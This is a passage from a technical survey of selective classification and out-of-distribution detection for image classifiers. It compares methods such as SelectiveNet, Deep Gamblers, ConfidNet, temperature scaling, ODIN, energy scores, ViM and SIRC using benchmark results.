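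The last term, L_h, is the auxiliary head's ordinary loss on all the training examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv found this head essential because, without it, the network would concentrate on a fraction c of the images before learning useful features and overfit to the wrong ones. They weighted the two parts of the loss equally, with α = 0.5.

Coverage on new images can still differ from the target. A network trained for 75% coverage answered 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The remedy is to set a threshold on the selection head's output so that the desired share of a separate validation set passes. The validation images need no labels, because the threshold only sets how many inputs the system answers.

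SelectiveNet needs a new training run for each target coverage. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, avoided this with a loss function that does not mention coverage. They gave a classifier with m classes one additional output for abstaining, and trained it like a gambler at a horse race who can keep some money in reserve. The softmax outputs divide the gambler's money among the m classes and the reserve. A bet on the correct class pays o times the stake, other bets pay nothing, and the reserve keeps its value. Training maximizes the average of

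log(o · p_y + p_{m+1})

where p_y is the output for the correct class and p_{m+1} is the reserve. With a payoff of o = 2.2, a network that puts 0.9 on one class and 0.1 on another ends with 1.98 if the first is correct and 0.22 if the second is. If it keeps half in reserve and divides the rest in the same proportions, it ends with 1.49 or 0.61. The reserve reduces the gain from a right answer but limits the damage from a wrong one, so the network learns to use it on difficult images. The system then rejects the inputs with the largest reserves.

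The payoff o controls how readily the network abstains. An ideal gambler bets nothing when no class has a probability above 1/o, which is 45% for o = 2.2. Useful payoffs lie between 1 and m, because betting is never justified below 1 and always justified above m. Low payoffs can make training difficult. On CIFAR-10, networks with o below 6.3 learned to abstain on everything unless Liu and colleagues first trained them as ordinary classifiers for 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

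Both papers report error rates on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16:

| Coverage | MSP | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers (o = 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% |

SelectiveNet had a lower error rate than MSP at every reduced coverage in the table, but some of the differences involve few images. At 70% coverage, each method answers 7,000 of the 10,000 test images, and MSP makes about 29 errors while SelectiveNet makes about 22. On SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs, SelectiveNet showed no gain at 95% coverage and reduced the error rate at 80% coverage from 0.61% to 0.53%.

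The results only partly support training a network for one particular coverage. When Geifman and El-Yaniv took the network trained for 90% coverage and reset its threshold to give 70%, its error rate was 0.51%, clearly worse than the 0.32% of the network trained for 70%. At 80% coverage, however, its error rate was 0.79%, slightly better than the 0.86% of the network trained for 80%. One network could therefore work at a range of nearby coverages.

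The results for Deep Gamblers are harder to compare because Liu and colleagues copied the SelectiveNet and MSP figures from the SelectiveNet paper, and their own network was more accurate at full coverage. Abstaining on 10% of the images reduced the error rate to 36% of its full-coverage value for both Deep Gamblers and SelectiveNet, and to 43% for MSP. By this measure, Deep Gamblers was no better than SelectiveNet at choosing which images to reject at 90% coverage, but it was better at 80%. At 70%, it was no better than MSP.

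Liu and colleagues attribute their gains to more than the additional output. One could compute an ideal gambler's reserve from the class probabilities, without training the network to produce it. They suggest that the new loss also leads the network to learn features that separate the classes better, and their plot of MNIST features shows the groups of digits further apart. If so, Deep Gamblers is partly a way to train a better classifier.

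### Predicting which answers are wrong

Another approach leaves the classifier's answers unchanged and trains a second network to assess them. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) noted that MSP tends to be high even when the answer is wrong, because it is always the largest softmax output. They proposed using the softmax output for the correct class instead, the true class probability (TCP). If a pet classifier gives a photograph a 0.73 probability of being a cat and 0.27 of being a dog, MSP is 0.73 whichever animal it shows, while TCP is 0.73 if it shows a cat and 0.27 if it shows a dog.

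With K classes, a TCP above 1/2 means the answer is right, because no other class can have a higher probability. A TCP below 1/K means the answer is wrong, because the outputs sum to one and at least one other class must therefore exceed 1/K. The TCPs of right and wrong answers can overlap only between these values, and Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap on CIFAR-10.

Computing TCP requires the correct label, which is not available for a new input, so Corbière and colleagues trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate it. ConfidNet takes the classifier's features as input, passes them through five further layers, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared difference between this number and the TCP on the labeled training images. The classifier stays frozen in the first stage. In the second, ConfidNet adjusts its own copy of the classifier's feature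 layers, which leaves the classifier's answers unchanged.

ConfidNet needs labeled data that include some of the classifier's mistakes, and an accurate network makes few on its own training images. Training ConfidNet on a held-out 10% of the data instead did not provide more errors on the easier datasets, and performance fell. Its target, the true class probability (TCP), partly makes up for the shortage because it also varies among correct answers, so ConfidNet can learn from those too. On CIFAR-10, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors was 50% when ConfidNet predicted TCP and 48% when it predicted only whether the answer was right.

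An older alternative learns no new network. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compared an input with stored training examples. Their Trust Score is

distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class

If an image is 2 units from the nearest cat image and 6 from the nearest dog image, the score is 3 for the answer "cat" and 1/3 for the answer "dog". A score below 1 means the input is closer to another class than to the one the classifier chose. Before measuring distances, the method can remove a fraction of each class's training examples from the regions where they are sparsest, so that a few outliers do not distort the result.

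Trust Score works with any classifier, including a black box, but it needs labeled examples and a space in which distances are meaningful, such as the raw input or one of a network's layers. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it disagrees. Where classes overlap, even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, so agreeing with it does not guarantee a correct answer. An input far from every class gets a score close to 1, because the score is a ratio of distances. For example, distances of 104 and 100 give a score of only 1.04.

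On five small benchmark datasets, Trust Score identified right and wrong answers better than the classifier's own confidence did, for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The advantage shrank as a network became more accurate. On larger image datasets, Trust Score gave little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative.

Corbière and colleagues compared all these scores on the same classifiers. The table gives the AUROC for failure prediction:

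| Dataset | MSP | Monte Carlo dropout | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| SVHN | 93.2% | 92.9% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 92.1% | 88.5% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.7% | 86.1% | 84.2% | 86.3% |

ConfidNet had the highest AUROC throughout, but it never beat MSP by more than 0.7 percentage points. Its advantage was larger on the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to finding rare errors: 57% against MSP's 38% on MNIST, and 50% against 45% on CIFAR-10. Trust Score did worse than MSP on the three harder datasets. Corbière and colleagues suggest that this is because distances become less meaningful as the number of dimensions grows.

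These gains were so small that they depended on which networks and datasets were tested. Rabanser and Papernot cite a large 2023 benchmark in which MSP was often hard to outperform.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Another line of research tried to make the MSP an accurate estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct. Guo and colleagues found that networks were more overconfident when they were deeper or wider, used batch normalization (which stabilizes training by rescaling the signals between layers), or were trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They offered a possible explanation but did not claim to have established the cause. Networks are usually trained to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y for an example whose correct class gets probability p_y. Raising p_y from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces this loss from 0.105 to 0.010. A large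 network that already classifies almost every training image correctly can therefore still reduce its loss by becoming more confident.

The excess confidence came with better accuracy. Late in one training run on CIFAR-100, the cross-entropy on the test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping training early to keep the probabilities realistic would have produced a less accurate classifier.

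Temperature scaling corrects miscalibration after training. It divides the logits by a constant T, chosen to minimize cross-entropy on held-out labeled examples. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction with a weight for every pair of classes, overfitted the held-out set and raised the calibration error to 25.5%.

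*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows why T is easy to fit. The loss is a convex function of 1/T, with a single minimum if the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong. If the classifier gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every MSP toward 1. This can happen when the held-out set is too small, and temperature scaling then makes the overconfidence worse.

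Corbière and colleagues stated that temperature scaling leaves the ranking of the confidence scores unchanged. This is true with two classes, because the MSP then depends only on the gap between two logits, and dividing every gap by the same constant preserves their order. With three or more classes it can fail, as an earlier example with logits showed. Mattei and Loureiro give a formula that works directly on the probabilities:

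new probability of class k = p_k^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + … + p_K^(1/T))

With T = 2, this means taking the square root of each probability and dividing by the sum of the roots. Consider two images and three classes:

| Image | Probabilities at T = 1 | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.40, almost 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.65, 0.175, 0.175 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Image B ranks first at T = 1 and second at T = 2. A higher temperature raises small probabilities relative to large ones. B has two moderately likely alternatives that both gain, while A has only one serious alternative. If a system accepts just one of these images, the temperature determines which. The order at T = 2 is better only if the classifier is more often wrong on images like B than on images like A, and minimizing the cross-entropy does not directly test this.

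Guo and colleagues tested networks from 2017 or earlier, so later designs may not be overconfident to the same degree. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined newer families of models with and without temperature scaling, because a model's general over- or underconfidence can hide other differences in calibration. Some calibration methods make confidence scores worse at ranking correct predictions above errors.

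### Where selective classifiers lose accuracy

By 2025 there were many ways to build a selective classifier, but it was often unclear why one fell short of a perfect ranking. Rabanser and Papernot addressed this by measuring the gap between a classifier's accuracy and that of a perfect ranking at each coverage. If a classifier has accuracy a at full coverage, a perfect ranking would give it 100% accuracy up to coverage a and a/c at any higher coverage c. For example, a classifier with 80% accuracy at full coverage could reach 0.80/0.90 = 88.9% at 90% coverage. If its actual accuracy there is 85%, the gap is 3.9 percentage points.

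Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper bound on this gap as a sum of separate terms, then add a fifth for practical problems:

| Source of the gap | What goes wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Some inputs are ambiguous even to the best possible classifier | Repeated or cleaner labels |
| Approximation error | The classifier is worse than the best possible one | A larger or better model |
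| Ranking error | The score puts inputs with a lower chance of being right ahead of ones with a higher chance | A score that uses more information |
| Statistical noise | The held-out set is too small to set the threshold precisely | More held-out data |
| Optimization and shift | Training stops short of the best solution, or live data differ from training data | Better training, or adaptation to the new data |

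The first term limits what any confidence score can do. If two identical smudged digits were written as a 4 and a 9, the classifier gives both the same answer and is wrong about one of them, and no score computed from the image can rank the right answer higher. In experiments with CIFAR images that several people had labeled, accuracy at a given coverage was lower for the images on which the labelers disagreed most. Larger networks came closer to the perfect ranking on CIFAR-100 and on a dataset of car models. The terms also interact. A larger network may both make fewer errors and rank them better, so an engineer cannot always attribute an improvement to one term.

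Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), presents the same analysis and concludes that monotone calibration, which preserves the order of the scores, cannot reduce the gap. The paper with Papernot makes a partial exception for temperature scaling because it can reorder inputs. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because the networks disagreed on some inputs and averaging moved those inputs down the ranking.

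Rabanser and Papernot also use this analysis to explain when a separate error predictor such as ConfidNet is worth training. If a second model can predict the classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own score can, the score leaves out useful information and some ranking error remains. They argue that if no second model can do better, little ranking error remains and a more elaborate score would add little.

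Changes in the data widened the gap further. Rabanser and Papernot tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on increasingly corrupted images, and a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital. The stronger the corruption, the further accuracy fell below that of a perfect ranking, because the classifiers made more errors with high confidence. All these inputs still belonged to the known classes. Rabanser and Papernot did not test inputs that a system should reject as out-of-distribution, and left them to future work.

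## Scores built to detect out-of-distribution inputs, 2017 to 2022

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers replaced MSP for OOD detection with scores based on the logits, the features, or extra training data. The reported gains over MSP were far larger than those for predicting a classifier's errors, where elaborate scores rarely beat MSP by much.

Researchers had two main complaints about softmax. One was that unfamiliar inputs, such as the measurement x = 12 in the earlier two-class example, can get an MSP near 1. The other, raised in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019), was that familiar inputs can get a low MSP. ImageNet, for example, has many classes that look alike. If a classifier can't tell which of two dog breeds a photograph shows, it may give each a probability of 0.5, even though dogs are familiar to it.

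Papers from this period usually report FPR95 along with AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax but changed what goes into it. Their method, ODIN, divides the logits by a temperature T, as calibration does, but T is often as high as 1,000. At such temperatures every softmax output is close to 1/K, and the small remaining differences determine the ranking:

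MSP ≈ 1/K + (v_max − v̄) / (K·T)

Here v_max is the largest logit and v̄ is the average of all K logits. At a high temperature, the score therefore ranks inputs by how far the largest logit exceeds the average, while at T = 1 the MSP depends mostly on how close the next-largest logits are to the largest.

Liang and colleagues use a photograph of a dog to explain why this helps. Its logit for "dog" is only slightly above the one for "cat" but far above the one for "truck". An unfamiliar image may have one large logit and several similar small ones. For example, the dog photograph might have logits of 6, 4 and −6 for dog, cat and truck, and the unfamiliar image might have 6, 0 and 0. The unfamiliar image would then have the higher MSP at T = 1, but the dog photograph would have the higher MSP at T = 1,000.

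ODIN's second step changes the image slightly before classifying it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x))

S is the MSP at temperature T, and the gradient ∇ₓ gives how each pixel affects log S. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the confidence. To a first approximation, log S rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images, so the same step raises their scores more. The step requires an extra backward and forward pass through the network.

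ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on crops from Tiny ImageNet when used with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. With a Wide ResNet, FPR95 fell less on the same images, from 38.9% to 23.4%.

A harder test used 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes for training and the other 20 as OOD inputs. This is near-OOD detection, because the new classes come from the same collection of photographs. ODIN reduced the DenseNet's FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1% on this test, but from 72.9% to 22.7% on Tiny ImageNet crops.

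These results also benefited from tuning on images from the OOD datasets used for testing. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each dataset to choose T and ε. An operator can't do this without knowing what unfamiliar inputs will arrive. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images appeared to matter little, but *Generalized ODIN* (2020), by Yen-Chang Hsu and colleagues, changed the procedure so that choosing ε needs no OOD data.

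### Maximum logit and energy

No temperature can separate the logits (5, 1, 1) from (2, −2, −2). Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and both sets have a leader that is 4 ahead of the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using the largest logit itself as the score. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) instead combined all the logits:

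energy score = log(exp(v₁) + … + exp(v_K))

Physicists' sign convention makes the energy the negative of this log-sum-exp, so familiar inputs should have low energy and a high score. The energy score is usually close to the largest logit, and its exact relation to MSP is

log MSP = v_max − energy score

MSP thus cancels most of the overall size of the logits, which the other two scores keep:

| Logits | MSP | Top logit minus average of the others | Maximum logit | Energy score |
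|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1 | 0.965 | 4 | 5 | 5.04 |
| 2, −2, −2 | 0.965 | 4 | 2 | 2.04 |
| 5, 4, 4 | 0.576 | 1 | 5 | 5.55 |

Liu and colleagues give a real example of the first two rows. A CIFAR-10 classifier's MSP was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 for a house number from SVHN, but the energy scores for the same two images were 11.19 and 7.11.

Large logits can indicate a familiar input because training raises the correct logit for each example and lowers the others. Moving the logits from (0, 0, 0) to (4, −2, −2) raises the energy score from 1.10 to about 4.0. An image without the patterns the network has learned may leave all the logits small.

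Liu and colleagues describe the energy score as aligned with the probability density of the inputs, but ordinary training does not guarantee this. Adding the same constant to every logit of an image raises its energy score by that constant without changing its softmax outputs or training loss. The absolute size of the logits is a side effect of training and can mislead. For example, a faint or half-hidden cat may produce small logits, and an unfamiliar image may happen to produce large ones.

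The third row of the table could describe an image of a dog of uncertain breed, in which case the high energy score is right and the low MSP would cause a false alarm. It could also describe an image that slightly resembles several classes but belongs to none. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that OOD inputs tend to have lower maximum logits than ID inputs but higher logits for the remaining classes. Those higher remaining logits raise the energy score, which makes the input look more familiar. The paper's own score is the average gap between the top logit and the others, which ranks inputs the same way as MSP at a very high temperature.

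Across six OOD datasets, the energy score reduced a CIFAR-10 network's average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised its AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On Textures, a set of close-up patterns, the AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

The benefit of using the maximum logit depended on the number of classes. It raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% for a network trained on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, and from 85.2% to 87.2% for one trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, where few classes overlap, the average rose only from 90.1% to 90.2%. Most of the gain on Places365 came from detecting noise, blobs and textures. Against photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, the AUROC rose from 61% to 64%, and FPR95 got slightly worse.

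### Distance from the training data

Another group of scores returned to the older idea of novelty as low density, but measured it in the network's features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the average feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around those averages. For an input with features z, the score is

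M(x) = max_c −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

This score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. Mahalanobis distance is measured relative to the usual spread in each direction. If features within a class have a standard deviation of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two directions are uncorrelated, a displacement of 4 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 16 in the second. The measurement x = 12, which Chow's rule failed to reject, would score −64 because it lies eight standard deviations from the nearer class average.

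Lee and colleagues justified the formula by noting that if every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities are exactly a softmax over linear functions of the features. This suggests, but does not prove, that features trained for a softmax classifier are roughly Gaussian within each class. To check, they assigned each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, which was about as accurate as using the softmax classifier.

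Much of the Mahalanobis score's reported gain came from adding a perturbation like ODIN's and a weighted sum of distances measured at several layers. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on SVHN, the FPR95 was 67.5% for MSP, 13.5% for ODIN, 45.5% for the Mahalanobis score alone, and 3.6% for the Mahalanobis score with both additions.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the Gaussian assumption on trained features in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and rejected it. Their score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It is the negative distance from a new input to its k-th nearest training example, measured after dividing each feature vector by its length. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, so a few stray training examples near an unfamiliar input cannot make it look familiar. Unlike Trust Score, which is a ratio of two distances, this score falls as an input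 moves away from all the classes.

Dividing by the length removes the feature magnitude that strongly affects the energy score, and Sun and colleagues found normalization essential to good performance. Magnitude can evidently be useful in one score and harmful in another. Their comparison used the same CIFAR-10 network for all these methods, and the table gives FPR95:

| OOD dataset | MSP | ODIN | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbors |
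|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 59.7% | 53.8% | 54.4% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| LSUN (scenes, cropped) | 45.2% | 10.9% | 10.2% | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 54.6% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 66.5% | 55.6% | 55.2% | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places365 | 62.5% | 43.4% | 42.8% | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 57.7% | 38.4% | 38.0% | 37.9% | 29.2% |

Nearest neighbors had the best average but was not the best on any single dataset. Mahalanobis was the best score on three datasets and worse than MSP on the other two, so testing only on SVHN and iSUN would have given a very different impression of it. Energy and ODIN performed almost identically, which favors energy because it has nothing to tune.

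Training with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, also lowered the average FPR95 for nearest neighbors to 11.1%. On the harder task of separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, the FPR95 was still 38.8%.

### The part of the features that logits ignore

When a network has more features than classes, some changes to the features leave every logit the same. For example, if a network has three features and its two logits depend only on the first two, the third feature can take any value without changing either logit. An unusual value of that feature could still be a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

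Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined this kind of information with the logits. Their method, virtual-logit matching, works in four steps:

1. Shift the features so that the constants in the logits disappear, then find the directions in which the training features are largest. Together these directions form the principal space.
2. For a new input, remove the part of the feature vector inside the principal space and measure the length r of what is left, called the residual.
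3. Multiply r by a constant α, chosen so that αr is on average as large as the maximum logit on the training data.
4. Treat αr as the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class and apply softmax. The probability of the extra class indicates how likely the input is to be OOD.

Suppose an input has logits 5, 1 and 1. If αr is 2, the extra class gets a probability of 0.05. If αr is 6, it gets 0.72, although the ordinary logits have not changed. Wang and colleagues show that, with the sign reversed so that higher means more familiar, ViM ranks inputs by

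energy score − αr

ViM combines a residual with the classifier's logits, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. The residual did worse on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs that calls for fine distinctions. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the residual does not depend on which class the input resembles. Logit-based scores did worse on Textures. On an ImageNet classifier called BiT, ViM had an average AUROC of 90.9% over four OOD datasets, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier method.

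ViM can use only the information in the network's features. A network trained on a fixed list of classes may discard details that don't help distinguish those classes, and in 2025 critics made this a general objection to using classifiers to detect OOD inputs.

Wang and colleagues also found faults in the test data. Some Textures images labeled "bubbly" show bubbles, which are an ImageNet class, and many supposedly OOD scenes in earlier benchmarks were indistinguishable from ImageNet photographs. They therefore checked 17,632 images by hand to build a new test set, OpenImage-O.

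### Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs

All the scores above work with an ordinary classifier. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich instead showed the network a large set of auxiliary outliers during training. The outliers need no class labels and must not overlap with the OOD test data. The network minimizes

average classification loss on ID examples + λ · average outlier loss

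For a classifier, the outlier loss pushes the softmax outputs toward 1/K for every class. It can be the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the outputs, −(1/K) Σ log p_k. With three classes, outputs of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on an outlier give a loss of 3.08, while equal outputs give the minimum, 1.10. The weight λ sets how much the outlier loss counts relative to classifying ID examples correctly. After training, the score is the ordinary MSP.

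Liu and colleagues compared Outlier Exposure with a variant that penalizes ID examples whose energy scores are too low and outliers whose energy scores are too high. Both used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, with the CIFAR images removed. These are the average FPR95 figures over six OOD datasets:

| Training set | MSP | Energy, no extra training | Outlier Exposure | Energy with outlier training |
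|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.0% | 33.0% | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4% | 73.6% | 58.1% | 47.6% |

The extra training changed the classification error by about half a percentage point at most, and it improved detection on CIFAR-10 much more than changing the score alone did. But the improvement depends on having training outliers from which the network can learn something that also applies to later ones. This is plausible for small photographs of everyday things, because the web provides a huge and varied collection. An engineer monitoring a medical scanner may have no comparable collection. Wang and colleagues also warn that this training can bias a detector toward the outliers used in it.

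### Do the rankings hold on other networks?

Most papers tested their scores on one or two networks and their own choice of OOD datasets, so the reported gains are hard to compare. The open-source benchmark OpenOOD put many methods into a common framework. Jingyang Zhang and colleagues released version 1.5 in 2023, adding large-scale tests on ImageNet that separate near-OOD from far-OOD data. They found that vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, often detected OOD inputs less well than convolutional networks such as ResNet, despite being more accurate. They suggested that many methods had become implicitly tuned to convolutional networks.

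In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) used OpenOOD to examine how training affects the scores. They tested 21 post-hoc methods on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The OOD data ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

The recipe made a large difference. The table gives FPR95 on iNaturalist for the maximum logit and for ReAct, a 2021 method that clips unusually large feature values before computing the energy score:

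| Training recipe | Classification accuracy | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 (both of these and more) | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

The most accurate classifier was the worst at detecting OOD inputs with either score. ReAct's FPR95 went from roughly half that of the maximum logit to above it. Krumpl and colleagues found that the newer recipes compress the features and narrow the range of maximum logits, so ID and OOD inputs overlap more. An unfamiliar image's logits are then no longer clearly smaller than a familiar image's, which makes the argument for the energy score much weaker.

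Across all 56 classifiers, average OOD detection improved with accuracy up to about the level of the original ResNet-50, then declined slightly. Much of the initial rise came from classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, which had lower accuracy. Above ResNet-50's level, accuracy and OOD detection were only very weakly correlated (−0.08).

Krumpl and colleagues also divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The category of OOD data accounted for 34%, mainly because near-OOD inputs are hard for every method. The pairing of method and classifier accounted for 21%, and the method alone for only 7%. When they left out the near-OOD data, the pairing's share rose to about a third. The pairing of method and OOD category accounted for 5%, so the best choice of score depended more on the classifier's training than on whether the OOD inputs were near or far.

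Far-OOD inputs were easier to detect on average, but results for digits, clothing images and synthetic patterns, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, varied the most from one classifier to another. A score that works on near-OOD inputs may therefore still miss far-OOD ones.

SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy score, had the best average rank, but that was only 5.2 out of 21, and its results varied widely between classifiers. GRAM, a 2020 method that compares feature statistics at many layers with those of the training data, came second at 6.5 and was more consistent, although it was no better than chance at detecting the classifiers' own errors. For heavily regularized classifiers, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distance or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbors and GRAM. For any other classifier, they recommend testing the scores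 on that classifier. Their smaller test on four vision transformers gave similar results.

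## Why better out-of-distribution detection can mean worse rejection, 2021 to 2024

In the usual OOD benchmarks, a good detector accepts every in-distribution input, including those the classifier gets wrong. An operator who wants to avoid wrong answers needs the detector to reject those inputs. Between 2021 and 2024, several groups retested the scores, counting misclassified inputs as ones to reject, and much of the reported improvement over maximum softmax probability (MSP) shrank or reversed.

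### Testing for errors and unfamiliar inputs together

*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) combined the two tests under the name unknown detection, which is the same as joint rejection. In its example, a classifier that tells lions from tigers should be confident only about the lions and tigers it classifies correctly, not about a misclassified tiger, a leopard or a car.

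The larger of their two benchmarks uses a classifier for 200 ImageNet classes, known as ImageNet-200. The near-OOD images come from 200 other, related ImageNet classes. For example, a can opener is near-OOD for a classifier trained on plungers, because both are hand tools. The far-OOD images show food, assorted objects and scenes, and exclude classes that resemble the classifier's own.

The table gives results for MSP and some of the ten other methods they tested. Places-82 is the set of scenes.

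| Method | Accuracy | AURC, ID inputs only | AURC, ID and OOD inputs | AUROC, ID against Places-82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.1% | 0.042 | 0.586 | 83.3% |
| ODIN | 81.1% | 0.045 | 0.590 | 83.8% |
| ReAct | 81.1% | 0.067 | 0.618 | 86.3% |
| Energy, fine-tuned on outliers | 80.8% | 0.074 | 0.625 | 77.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | 83.2% | 0.034 | 0.576 | 84.8% |
| Average of five networks | 84.3% | 0.030 | 0.570 | 84.9% |

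The joint AURCs are high because the test mixes 10,000 ID images with almost 35,000 OOD ones, and every accepted OOD image counts as an error. With the MSP network's accuracy, even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 0.51.

ReAct detected scenes better than MSP but was worse at joint rejection, partly because it ranked the classifier's own errors badly and partly because it did much worse on food photographs, with an AUROC of 68% against MSP's 81%. ODIN's small disadvantage is within the variation between training runs.

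Kim and colleagues also found that one popular set of OOD scenes contained artifacts from careless resizing. The Mahalanobis score's published AUROC for separating CIFAR-100 from those scenes was 98.2%. On properly resized scenes, with a classifier for 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes, its AUROC was 51.8%, hardly better than chance.

The benchmark compares whole systems, so it can't isolate the effect of a score. Averaging five networks gave the best joint rejection, but it also gave the most accurate classifier. Fine-tuning on outliers for the energy method lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on the smaller CIFAR benchmark, so there were more errors to reject.

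### Where energy's advantage comes from

Xia and Bouganis avoided this problem by keeping the classifier fixed and changing only the score. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-200 five times, with an average error rate of 19%, and tested it against nine OOD datasets. On iNaturalist, the energy score was better than MSP at separating OOD images from ID ones. But when they divided the ID images into correct and misclassified ones, the advantage looked different:

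| Measure | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, correct against iNaturalist | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| AUROC, correct against misclassified | 90.4% | 82.1% |
| iNaturalist images accepted when 95% of correct ones are | 33.2% | 31.7% |
| Misclassified images accepted when 95% of correct ones are | 52.1% | 69.8% |

Energy separated the OOD images from the correct ones about as well as MSP did. It was better at OOD detection because it gave misclassified images scores closer to those of correct images.

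To see why this helps, suppose a classifier gets 190 of 1,000 ID images wrong. An OOD detector that must accept 950 of the images can reject only 50, so it has to accept at least 140 misclassified ones. MSP tends to give misclassified images low scores, so the threshold has to be low, and many OOD images also pass. Energy gives the misclassified images higher scores, so the threshold doesn't have to be as low.

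Someone who wants correct answers would instead set the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images. Suppose the system receives these 1,000 ID images and 1,000 from iNaturalist. With MSP, it also accepts about 99 misclassified images and 332 OOD images, a total of 431 failures. With energy, it accepts about 133 and 317, a total of 450, so energy lets through more failures even though it is better at OOD detection.

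Xia and Bouganis expected a softmax-based score to be good at finding ID errors, because cross-entropy training fits the softmax outputs to the probability of each class given the input. The energy score and most other OOD scores depart from those outputs. Other scores can still rank errors better than softmax does. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2024) divided the logits by a measure of their overall size and used the largest result as the score. This considerably improved selective classification for many networks. Like the energy score, their score is based on the logits, but it discards the overall magnitude that the energy score keeps.

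### Combining two scores with SIRC

Xia and Bouganis wanted to detect more OOD inputs without losing MSP's ability to find errors. Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), uses two scores from the same network. The main score, S₁, is either MSP or the negative entropy of the softmax outputs, Σ p_k log p_k, which is highest when one class has nearly all the probability. The second score, S₂, comes from the features and should be lower for OOD inputs. For S₂, they tried the sum of the features' absolute values and the negative of ViM's residual.

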